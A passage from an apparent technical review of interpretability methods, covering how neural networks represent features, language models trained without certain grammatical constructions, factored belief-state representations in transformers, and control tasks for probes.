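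Every network was trained for the same number of steps, but when training stopped, those trained at 0 nm had not fully converged and some trained at +10 nm had begun to overfit. A difference between two rows might therefore come from how far training had progressed rather than from what the networks learned from the images.

In a second series, Rangel DaCosta and Scott matched the networks by loss. They trained 4,096 networks on randomly chosen combinations of lens errors and saved each one once its loss on held-out images from its own condition fell below 0.05. They then ran 72,864 out-of-distribution evaluations on the 3,089 networks that reached this level. Matching by loss excluded about a quarter of the networks, probably disproportionately from conditions that passed on less information, because those were harder to learn.

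The researchers then asked whether the lens settings alone could predict the losses. Let T(q) be the strength with which a training condition passes on detail of spatial frequency q (fine detail has a high frequency), and T′(q) the strength for a test condition. They measured the overlap as

σ = ∫ |T(q)| |T′(q)| dq / ∫ |T(q)|² dq

Suppose, for example, that there are only two frequencies. The training condition passes them at strengths 1 and 0, and the test condition passes both at 0.5. The overlap is 0.5/1 = 0.5. If the two conditions swap roles, it is 0.5/(0.25 + 0.25) = 1. The measure is deliberately asymmetric, like the grid, because a network trained on both frequencies is better prepared for images with only one than a network trained on one is for images with both.

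Out-of-distribution loss rose smoothly as the overlap fell. When the overlap was close to 1 and the test images carried about as much information as the training images, the loss was close to the in-distribution loss. The method failed when Rangel DaCosta and Scott changed the arrangement of atoms in the particles instead of the imaging, so it isn't a general way to predict failure.

### Varying how features go together

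A grid of losses does not show what the networks represent. To study this, a researcher can vary how two features co-occur in the training data and probe the resulting networks.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained new image classifiers for each level of correlation between two features. The pictures showed objects that had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They assigned each shape a partner colour, for example, and varied how often the two appeared together, from 10% of the time (independent) to 100% (fully coupled). They then measured how well a linear probe could read each feature, compared with the same architecture before training.

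When colour and shape were fully coupled, either would have been enough to classify the pictures. The networks didn't represent them equally. In AlexNet, an older image classifier, a probe could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers it read shape less well than before training. When shape and texture were coupled, the networks favoured shape. In both cases they favoured the feature that a probe could read more easily from an untrained network. (As in the two-number example, a probe can reveal such a difference only on test inputs in which the two features vary separately.)

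When one feature determined the correct answer and another was only correlated with it, the correlated feature was usually no easier to decode from the trained network than from an untrained one. Strengthening the correlation made little difference until the two features matched 90% of the time.

Networks can also rely on an easier feature more than on a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute, and the other half carried a hard one based on XOR. They measured how much the networks relied on each feature by making each one uninformative in turn. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the correct answer only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time.

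A probe could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, but it could decode the easy feature fairly well even when that feature was useless for the task.

### Equal use and unequal variance

Two features can also matter equally to a network's outputs but explain very different shares of the variance in its activations. In an experiment from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, networks were trained to report two independent features of their input. The easy feature was the value of one binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The trained networks got both right on every held-out example. Yet in the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues,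 2025).

This is possible because the output layer can compensate for the scale of the hidden neurons. Suppose two hidden neurons hold 3e and d, where e is the easy feature and d is the hard one, and both features take the values 1 or −1. The neurons' variances are 9 and 1, so e accounts for 90% of the total. If the output layer divides the first neuron by 3 and copies the second, both outputs are correct, so the task doesn't require the factor of 3.

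A researcher who plotted only the direction of greatest variance would see two clusters for e and no trace of d. Comparisons between networks are also misleading. One method computes the squared distances between every pair of a network's activations for the four combinations of e and d, then correlates them with the same distances in another network. By this measure, a network that computes both features is almost identical to one that computes only e, with a correlation of 0.99, but quite unlike one that computes only d, with a correlation of −0.41.

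Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone. Networks trained only on hard features did not look particularly similar to each other, even when they had learned the same task.

The gap arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed it. It also arises partly because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways, which produce different intermediate activations. For example, they can compute XOR as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Frequency also matters. Features present in 10% of training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the networks had learned both perfectly.

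To check that the network used the weakly represented hard feature, the researchers changed the activations directly. Moving them along the direction for the hard feature flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a much smaller shift than flipping the answer about the easy feature, as expected if the hard feature occupies a smaller range.

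The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In one set of image experiments, colour was the easiest feature for both plain convolutional networks and ResNets to learn. The plain networks represented colour most strongly, but the ResNets favoured shape. Training with one popular optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

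Differences between seeds therefore vary in size from feature to feature. Hermann and Lampinen found an average similarity of 0.624 between two networks trained to recognise shape, but only 0.408 between two trained to recognise texture, the harder task. If a researcher trains one network on each task and their geometry differs, the difference might be no larger than that between two runs of the texture task.

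### Language models that have not seen a construction

Researchers apply the same design to language models by removing a grammatical construction from the training text. A common test uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. The model is correct on a pair if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores about 50%.

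In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of English. For each of four constructions, they trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences that contained it. The table shows two of the four. Negative polarity items are words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Wh-island effects are restrictions on how questions can be formed.

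| Training tokens | Polarity items, full text | Polarity items, filtered | Wh-islands, full text | Wh-islands, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 34.0% | 18.0% | 21.8% | 12.6% |
| 130 million | 41.0% | 26.0% | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.0% | 46.0% | 39.3% | 27.8% |
| 5.6 billion | 86.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% | 44.5% |

Comparing the scores within a row shows the effect of removing the sentences. At 5.6 billion tokens, removing the sentences with polarity items lowered the model's score by 32 points, to near chance, so what the model learned depended heavily on those sentences. This test has only 100 pairs, but sampling error alone can't plausibly explain a difference that large.

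Comparisons down the columns are less reliable. The filtered models improved from 18% to 54% on polarity items, which suggests that other sentences also affect the preference, or that the filter missed more examples in the larger texts. But the 5.6-billion-token model also has a larger architecture than the others. A model with no preference would score about 50%, so a score of 18% reflects a systematic preference for the wrong sentence rather than a failure to learn.

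Facts were harder to remove. The researchers trained a model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts whose two parts, such as a city and a country, appeared together at least ten times. For the filtered version, they removed every sentence they could find that contained both parts, along with sentences about either part alone if it was rare enough. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Some answers became correct after filtering, so the intervention changed more than the knowledge it targeted. For instance, removing Warsaw could eliminate a likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

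A model may also learn a construction without seeing it. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 100 million words of text resembling what children hear and read. Only 0.22% of sentences were direct evidence for one rule about forming questions, and 0.067% for a rule about words like "herself". Models trained on as little as 10 million words still did better than chance overall, and the amount of direct evidence alone could not explain how the models' learning differed from children's.

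Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for sentences that teach a model a grammatical construction without containing it. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a trained model's preferences would change if a given training sentence had more weight. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it and picked the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text. They then retrained the model without the sentences they had picked.

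Each retrained model had the same starting weights and order of data as the model it was compared with. For each one, the researchers also trained a control model without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 phenomena and all five sets of starting weights. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. A general lack of data can't explain this. Neither can general damage to the model's grammar, because removing the sentences chosen for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. However, the largest losses tended to be on phenomena that the original models had not learned well, so they aren't good examples of a model losing a securely learned rule.

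These experiments show which sentences affect the outcome of training. If a model still learns a construction after direct examples are filtered out of its training text, those examples are unnecessary for that architecture, but a model trained on the full text may have relied on them anyway. Whether or not the model learns the construction, the experiments don't show how a model represents the rule.

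The computing needed to train models limits how many seeds researchers can use. Dai and colleagues had to retrain 150 models just to compare influential with random sentences, which was manageable because the models had only about 67 million parameters and the text about 2.4 million sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues used far more text and only one seed, and they estimate that repeating their reported experiments would take about 730 hours on a graphics processor. One of their filtered models gained 3.6 points on another construction. This gain could easily be chance, and there is no good way to tell without more seeds.

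### Comparing models that others trained

Comparing networks that other people have already trained takes less compute, but these networks usually differ in several ways at once.

In *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys* (2023), Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues examined two released networks that estimate two properties of the universe from simulated maps. One was trained on gas temperature maps from the TNG simulation. On maps from another simulation, SIMBA, its R² for the two properties fell from 0.99 and 0.98 to 0.16 and −10.61. The other was trained on maps of total matter from SIMBA, and its scores didn't change on maps from TNG. On unfamiliar maps, the representations in the failing network's layers were much more similar to one another than usual, while those in the successful network kept roughly their usual pattern.

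Gondhalekar and colleagues conclude that robust networks modify their representations from layer to layer and that networks that fail don't. But the two cases they compare differ in the quantity mapped, the simulation used for training and the direction of the shift. They also note that the shift in the matter maps looks smaller. If the inputs barely changed, the activations would barely change either, however the network worked. With only two networks, we can't tell whether the activations differ because of how the networks work or because of these other differences.

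In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) compared 16 robust image encoders from the CLIP family, which learn from pictures paired with text, with less robust models of the same architectures. Only the robust models had outlier features, meaning features with unusually large values. The CLIP encoders also represented more distinct concepts, but the number of concepts didn't track robustness, and the authors suspect that the extra concepts came from training with text.

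Matching the architectures rules out differences in architecture as the explanation for the outlier features. The less robust models still differed from the robust ones in their training images, their training objective or both. Some were trained on ImageNet with class labels, which changes both the images and the objective. Others were trained with CLIP's objective on captioned ImageNet images, which is a closer comparison, though the size and variety of the data can still differ. The outlier features could contribute to robustness, or large and varied training data could independently produce both the features and the robustness. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to vary the data one property at a time and train new encoders on each version, which is the work that using released models avoids.

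## Independent and coupled factors in sequence models with known geometry

Training a new network for each condition is much easier when the networks are small and the data are artificial. For some artificial sequences, researchers can also calculate the geometry that an ideal predictor's internal states would have and check whether a trained network's activations match it.

### Belief states

The sequences come from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step, it randomly moves to another state or stays in the same one, and emits a token. An observer sees only the tokens.

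Most of the experiments below use a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens: 0, 1 and 2. In one version, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token that matches its new state with probability 0.6, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.2.

An observer who knows these numbers can calculate the probability of each state from the tokens so far. These three probabilities are the belief state. If the observer starts with 1/3 for each state and the first token is 0, the belief state becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The process may change state before the next token, so the probabilities become (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). If the next token is also 0, the observer multiplies them by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and rescales them to sum to 1, which gives about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). If it is 1 instead, the result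 is about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

The belief state contains everything in the past tokens that helps predict future ones, so a network that predicts well needs to compute something equivalent. The three probabilities sum to 1, so any two determine the third, and all possible belief states lie on a triangle.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) found that small trained transformers represent belief states. A linear map could recover the arrangement of the belief states on the triangle from the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer carries at each position in a sequence and that each layer adds to. The paper contrasts this finding with the natural intuition that a transformer must represent the hidden states themselves and the probabilities of moving between them.

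### Adding dimensions or multiplying them

Now suppose five three-state processes run side by side. A joint representation holds a probability for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of their states. Because the probabilities sum to 1, they vary in 242 dimensions. A factored representation holds a separate belief state for each process. Each belief state varies in two dimensions, so the total is 10. For N such processes, the joint representation needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions and the factored one needs 2N.

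A factored representation achieves this saving without losing information if the observer's beliefs about the processes are independent. Take two processes with two states each. If the observer gives state 1 a probability of 0.8 in one process and 0.6 in the other, the joint probabilities are the products 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. But if the observer knows only that both processes are in the same state, the separate beliefs are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as if the observer knew nothing. A factored representation therefore can't record that the states match.

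A linear probe can't distinguish the two kinds of representation, because it can read each process's belief state from either one. The probability that one process is in state 1 is a sum of joint probabilities, and a linear probe can compute sums. The number of dimensions the activations span is more informative, because a network that stored all the products would have activations that curve through the full joint space even when the beliefs are independent.

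### Five factors in one token

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which kind transformers learn. They combined three Mess3 processes with two copies of a process called Bloch Walk. No finite hidden Markov model can produce Bloch Walk, but an observer can track it with a vector that varies in two dimensions, so the totals of 10 and 242 still apply.

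At each step, every process emits a sub-token. Each of the three Mess3 processes has three possible sub-tokens and each of the two Bloch Walk processes has four, so there are 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination is encoded as a single numbered token. For example, the sub-tokens 1, 0, 2, 3 and 1 become token 208. Changing the first sub-token to 2 gives token 209, but nothing in the input marks 208 and 209 as related. The network must learn from the sequences alone that five processes produced them.

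The main network had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. After training, a linear regression on its activations recovered all five belief geometries accurately. Shai and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether the representation is factored or joint.

They therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which activations vary most. The effective dimensionality is the number of these directions needed to explain 95% of the variance. It should be 10 for a factored representation and about 135 for a joint one. It was about 100 before training, fell below 10 early in training, and then levelled off at 11.

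Networks with a residual stream of 480 numbers instead of 120 gave similar results, so the low count probably isn't just because 120 numbers can't hold 242 dimensions. Results were also similar with sequences of 33 and 101 tokens instead of eight. The factoring even appeared in the embedding table, which turns each token into its first list of numbers. After training, this table had about 12 significant dimensions, two for each Mess3 process and three for each Bloch Walk, as expected if it stores the sub-tokens separately.

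Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. A simple recurrent network of width 32 needed about 10 components, but one of width 64 needed about 16.

### Varying one factor at a time

Shai and colleagues used a procedure they call "vary-one" to test whether each process had its own subspace. They fixed the sub-token sequences of four processes, ran the trained network on many sequences for the fifth, and subtracted the average activation, which left only the variation due to the fifth process. They repeated this for many fixed settings of the other four and took the principal components of the pooled results as that process's subspace.

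Vary-one is a fixed-model test. Its sets of inputs are artificial, because five independent processes would almost never produce a large batch in which four of them repeat exactly. But the training process could easily have produced each sequence on its own, so the test provides little evidence about how the network handles unfamiliar sequences. It is meant to separate sources of variation that are mixed in ordinary data.

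The five subspaces had 14 effective dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled. If they had shared many directions, the pooled count would have been much lower. Shai and colleagues treat the near-equality of the two counts as a sign that the subspaces are nearly orthogonal, but equal counts would show only that the subspaces share no direction. For example, two lines at 45 degrees have one dimension each and two together, even though they are not orthogonal.

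Their other measure tests orthogonality directly by averaging cos² θ over the angles between two subspaces. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces, 1 if one contains the other, and 0.5 for the two lines. During training, this overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only for the first two principal components of each, as expected if each belief state occupies its own plane.

The procedure works only if the researcher can vary one process without affecting the others. When one process influences another, Shai and colleagues recommend using the directions found by regression instead.

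### Dependent factors and noisy tokens

Shai and colleagues also trained a network on a chain of the same kinds of process, in which the sub-token from one process set the probabilities governing the next. This made the hidden states of the five processes statistically dependent, but the effective dimensionality again fell to about 10.

A factored representation still loses nothing here, provided that the initial beliefs are independent. The token reveals every sub-token, so an observer always knows which version of each process is running and can update each belief separately. More generally, a factored representation can represent coupled data without loss as long as the beliefs stay independent once the observer has seen the tokens.

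Noise can break that independence. In further runs, Shai and colleagues replaced each token, with probability ε, by a random one. Suppose two hidden states are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, a token encodes both, and ε is 0.5. After the token (1, 1), the probability that both states are 1 is 0.625, and the probability for each one separately is 0.75. If the observer then learned that one state was really 0, the token must have been a random replacement, so the probability that the other state is 1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. A factored representation can't represent this dependence between the states.

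They trained separate networks at eight noise levels, from 0 to 0.5. In all of them, the effective dimensionality first fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. It stayed close to 10 at noise levels up to 0.05, but at 0.1 and above it later rose, and the loss fell as the networks learned to use the connections between processes. Even at 0.5, the final distribution of variance looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

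Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, because the models learn a factored solution first even when it predicts less well than a joint one. The separate-training design is suited to testing this kind of claim.

But the early collapse has another possible explanation. In this task, a network can gain more from tracking each process separately than from tracking the connections between them. A training method that learns the most useful patterns first would pass through a stage with about 10 dimensions even if it had no preference for factors. A researcher could separate the two explanations by using a process in which most of the gain comes from the connections.

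The evidence for the noisy runs is also mainly variance counts, which can miss features that matter to the output, as in experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. At low noise, a network could encode some of the connections in the remaining 5% of the variance.

### Agents that respond to each other

In the dependent chain, influence runs only one way, whereas *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies two simulated agents that influence each other. Each agent has a hidden memory state, receives the other's last output, and then emits an output and updates its memory. A transformer learns to predict the stream of paired outputs.

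Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if an observer's beliefs about two interacting agents start out independent, they remain independent, because the agents affect each other only through their outputs and the observer sees all of those. The observer can therefore track the agents without a joint representation, though it also has to carry one agent's last output forward as part of its state. If one agent has three memory states and the other has two memory states and two possible outputs, the factored representation needs (3 − 1) + (2 × 2 − 1) = 5 dimensions and the joint one needs 3 × 4 − 1 = 11.

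Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that, for any pair of simultaneous sequences, there is a pair of agents in feedback that could produce it. So a factored description always exists, although it saves dimensions only when the agents' memories are small enough. Finding a subspace for each agent is evidence that the network uses this description, but not that the data had exactly two real sources. The researchers note that a process may have several factored descriptions, and that it is not yet known which one a transformer favours.

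By the end of training, a linear probe could read both agents' belief states from the last layer with an R² of at least 0.992. But when the agents' roles were swapped, a probe on the untrained network already scored at least 0.83. So the improvement during training, which reduced the unexplained share of the variance by a factor of 40 to 280, is more informative than the final score.

To see how the representation grows, Ehrlich and colleagues arranged two to five agents in a circle, where each received its neighbour's last output, as in the game "telephone". Each additional agent adds eight dimensions to a factored representation but multiplies the size of a joint one by about nine. With three agents, a factored representation needs at most 24 dimensions and a joint one at most 728. With five, these limits rise to 40 and 59,048.

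These maximums are a poor comparison for the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance, because beliefs vary much more in some directions than in others. With three agents, the ideal joint beliefs need only 19 components to reach 95%, so a researcher who measured 19 and compared it with 24 and 728 would wrongly conclude that the representation was factored.

Ehrlich and colleagues instead applied the same 95% threshold to the ideal beliefs. For three, four and five agents, the trained networks' component counts were within one of those for the factored beliefs. The joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 components, between 2.5 and 11 times as many. Counts were similar for networks with residual streams between 60 and 240 wide.

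### Editing one agent's belief

To test whether the network uses these representations, Ehrlich and colleagues changed its belief about one agent and measured the effect on its predictions. They call this "belief patching".

They first fitted a linear map from both agents' belief states to the last layer's activations. Then they took one agent's belief state at the same position in a different sequence and subtracted the current one. They used the map to convert this difference into a change in activations, and added it to the network's activations. The edited network's predictions should match those of an ideal observer whose beliefs had changed about that agent only.

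The score is the share of the gap to this target that the edit closes, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the divergence is 0.50 without the edit and 0.01 with it, the edit closes 98% of the gap. In the main experiment, edits to either agent's belief closed about 98%. Partial edits to a belief moved the predictions by a matching amount. Compared with the probe scores, these results are much stronger evidence that the output depends on the two belief states.

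Ehrlich and colleagues report that it was crucial to fit a map from beliefs to activations instead of inverting the probes, because probes sometimes seemed to find directions that reflect the belief state but have little effect on the output.

Patching also failed in some cases. In two loops that included a process called the simple nonunifilar source, edits closed only 74%, 90% and 69% of the gap, and one kind of edit moved the predictions 41% farther from the target. Ehrlich and colleagues leave the cause to future research. The agents' subspaces were not orthogonal, even where patching worked. Across the experiments, 13% to 58% of the subspace for one agent's belief overlapped with those of the others, so beliefs can be edited separately even when their subspaces aren't orthogonal.

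Patching often creates a pair of beliefs that no single sequence could produce, so it tests the network on unfamiliar internal states. But the edit comes after the last layer, so it affects only the final output step. The experiment is good evidence that this step can use an unfamiliar pair of beliefs correctly. It doesn't test whether the earlier layers would keep updating the two beliefs separately if the incoming tokens were unfamiliar.

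### Hiding one agent's outputs

The factored description requires the observer to see both agents' outputs. If one agent's outputs are hidden, the observer has to guess what that agent sent and how the other responded, and beliefs about the two become entangled. Removing information from the sequence can therefore increase the number of dimensions needed to predict it.

Ehrlich and colleagues tested this prediction with pairs of agents, each with five memory states and three possible outputs. For each of five random versions of the process, they trained one network on both agents' outputs and a separate network on each agent's outputs alone. For the ideal beliefs, the 95% count was 8 with both agents visible and between 18 and 22 with one hidden. The table gives the counts for the trained networks.

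| Version of the process | Both agents visible | Only one agent visible | Only the other visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 24 |
| 2 | 21 | 42 | 27 |
| 3 | 13 | 27 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 23 |
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 34 |
| Average | 16.0 | 28.0 | 26.6 |

The network trained on both outputs had the lowest count in every row. Each network also had its own random seed, so any single difference could be partly due to chance. But if the order within each row were random, the probability that this network would have the lowest count in all five rows would be 1 in 243.

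The difference also holds at a threshold of 99% of the variance but disappears at 80%, where the averages are 5.8, 6.4 and 6.2. The fully observing networks needed 16 components on average, compared with 8 for the ideal beliefs, so much of the variance near the threshold probably reflects something other than the belief states.

Like the runs with noisy tokens, this experiment uses separately trained models. It shows that the same architecture and training method can produce representations with more dimensions when these help fit the data, so any bias towards factored representations isn't due to an inability to learn others.

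A network may also divide its work by stages instead of by causes. Ehrlich and colleagues report that Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026), in *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, found this in transformers trained on constrained random walks. One stage summarised the past and another turned the summary into predictions. Variants of the task shared the intermediate representation.

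### A hidden variable in ordinary-looking text

All these experiments use toy languages whose rules the researchers know completely. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known hidden variable to text written by a language model.

Jerpelea generated the training text with Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. He first chose eight unrelated directions in its activations using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many directions, few of which are active at once. At every token, he pushed the model's activations along one of the eight. The direction followed a hidden Markov chain arranged as a ring, staying the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to one of its two neighbours. This produced 400,000 documents that looked like ordinary text. He then trained a new transformer, the student, on these documents alone.

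He trained two control models. One learned from text that Gemma wrote without any pushing. The other learned from text with the same eight directions and the same chance of keeping the current direction, but when the direction changed, it could jump to any of the other seven. It had the same exposure to the directions as the student but no ring to learn.

An ideal observer with full access to Gemma could identify the current direction 76.2% of the time. Jerpelea fitted a linear probe on each network to predict this observer's belief state, using documents from the ring-shaped process. The student's probe had an R² of 0.49 and predicted the direction correctly 57.7% of the time. The probe for the control with random jumps had an R² of 0.41 and was correct about 52% of the time. The probe for the control trained on ordinary text had a low R².

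Most of the student's score therefore doesn't depend on having learned the ring. Given enough tokens, a network that recognises the effects of each direction can often identify which one is active. Having learned the ring should help mainly after a change. Consistent with this, the student and the random-jump control were indistinguishable on the part of each document before the first change.

Jerpelea also examined whether the eight states themselves form a ring, separately from how beliefs about them vary. The student's average activations for each state formed a circle in the right order, but this could be an artefact. After a change of state, the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which in these documents is always a neighbour. Averaging would then pull each state's average towards those of its neighbours, creating a circle even if the network doesn't arrange the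 states in one.

He therefore recalculated the averages using only tokens before the first change. The circle disappeared from the two main directions of variation, but a search of all directions still found a ring. With the states in their true order, the ring explained 38% of the variance between the eight averages, more than with any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In both control models, the true order ranked near the middle.

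That ranking is strong evidence of a ring in this student, but the ring is faint. Eight averages vary in at most seven dimensions and the fitted circle uses two of them, so by chance a typical ordering would explain 2/7 of the variance, or about 29%. Jerpelea also ran no causal tests, so the student may not use the ring to predict anything. The study supports the claim that networks track hidden variables in more realistic text, but it doesn't test whether the planted variable has a subspace separate from everything else the student represents.

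### Moving a trained network to coupled inputs

Neither Shai and colleagues nor Ehrlich and colleagues report testing a network trained on independent factors, with its weights unchanged, on sequences in which the factors are coupled. The theory suggests what such a test could show, but the rest of this section is reasoning, not an experimental result.

Suppose a network has learned to track two independent Mess3 processes separately, and a researcher then gives it sequences in which both processes always share the same hidden state but still emit their sub-tokens independently. If both sub-tokens are 0 at the first step, a network that keeps using its old computation gives the matching state a probability of 0.6 in each process. An ideal observer who knew about the coupling would treat the two sub-tokens as evidence about a single state. The three states would then have weights of 0.36,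 0.04 and 0.04, so the matching state would have a probability of about 0.82. The observer would assign a probability of 0.23 to both sub-tokens being 0 again at the next step, compared with 0.15 for the network.

The network's predictions would be worse than they could be because its factored structure had persisted. Measuring only behaviour would suggest that the network had failed, while finding the two belief states still in their own subspaces would suggest that the learned computation was robust, and both descriptions would be correct.

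A nonlinear network might keep the two belief states apart on typical sequences but let them interfere on unusual ones, so finding that they stay apart would be informative. It wouldn't show that the network would have learned separate factors from coupled data, though, because its weights are fixed during the test.

Answering that question requires training new networks on the coupled sequences. In this example, a single two-dimensional belief state would be enough for perfect prediction. A new network might learn this belief state directly or pass through a factored stage first, as the networks trained on noisy tokens appeared to do. Neither result would show how the original network handles those sequences.

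The longer the sequences, the less familiar the coupled inputs are. Suppose a stricter coupling made the two processes always emit the same sub-token. Two independent Mess3 processes agree at all eight positions of a short sequence with a probability of at least 1/3⁸, or 1 in 6,561. Shai and colleagues trained on batches of 25,000 short sequences, so each batch would contain on average at least about four such cases, and a network could learn to handle them. In sequences of 101 tokens, complete agreement would practically never occur, so the test would be much more clearly out-of-distribution.

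### Why two factors can look like one

Dimension counts can be misleading when the inputs are coupled. Suppose the network stores the two belief states, b₁ and b₂, in orthogonal planes, so its activations are

h = A b₁ + B b₂

where the columns of the matrix A span one plane and those of B span the other. When the processes are independent, b₁ and b₂ vary separately and the activations span four dimensions. When the two processes always emit the same sub-tokens, b₁ and b₂ are equal. The activations are then (A + B) b₁, which spans only two dimensions.

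The network still has two planes after the change, because A and B come from the weights, which are the same as before. But the inputs now always move the activations equally in both planes, so a researcher who counted dimensions before and after the change might mistakenly conclude that the network had merged its two factors.

Imperfect coupling can also have this effect. If each coordinate of b₁ has correlation ρ with the matching coordinate of b₂, and all the coordinates have the same variance and are otherwise uncorrelated, the two largest components explain (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. At ρ = 0.9 this is exactly 95%, so the effective dimensionality is already 2.

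To avoid this mistake, the researcher can use vary-one inputs to find the two planes, then project the coupled activations onto each. If the network still tracks both belief states, each projection will follow the belief state for its own process. Fitting a new probe on the coupled inputs wouldn't help because it could read either belief state from either plane, as in the two-number example.

A network trained only on perfectly coupled sequences would probably also have a count of 2, but perhaps because it had learned only one belief state. Vary-one inputs wouldn't give a fair comparison with the first network. Two Mess3 processes have nine combinations of sub-tokens, each with its own token, and training would have included only the three whose sub-tokens match. The network's response to the other six would depend largely on its random starting weights. If the training sequences coupled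 the processes strongly but not perfectly, all nine tokens would appear, and the researcher could compare the two networks on the same decoupled inputs.

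## Controls for probes and geometric measurements

A good probe score can have several explanations besides learned structure. The probe may have learned the task by itself, or an untrained network might give the same score. The property may already be easy to read from the input, or the method may find patterns in almost any activations. When a score falls on unfamiliar inputs, the cause may be a change in the inputs that is unrelated to the property. Each explanation needs its own control.

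### Did the probe learn the task itself?

The usual control for probes comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They fitted probes to the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. They also fitted the same kinds of probe to a control task, which gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Because these tags are random, a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag.

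Even perfect memorisation has a limit, because the probe can't memorise tags for words missing from its training text. If 95% of the words in the test text also appear in the training text, and guesses are right 10% of the time on the rest, the best possible score is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 95.5%.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
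|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large nonlinear one are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the nonlinear probe's score is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe also gets 92.8% on tags that ELMo can't have learned. Shrinking its hidden layer barely reduced accuracy and made memorising harder. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise a probe, didn't reliably help.

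Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity rose only because accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. This makes memorised words a less likely explanation for the second layer's score, but it doesn't show that the layer represents grammar better.

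Later papers criticised the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation, which isn't much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model and scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe by this measure, although another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels is always due to the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, and reports that this doesn't need the careful probe tuning that selectivity does.

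The random labels should also match the shortcut the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUC was 0.284 higher than the shuffled controls' for one model and 0.263 higher for the other, so position can't explain all of their success.

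Refitted probes also need a random-label control on the unfamiliar inputs, because they learn from labelled examples of those inputs. A researcher can assign random labels to the same examples and fit the same kind of probe. A frozen probe cannot memorise the labels of the unfamiliar inputs, although it may have memorised the labels it was trained on.

### Would an untrained network give the same score?

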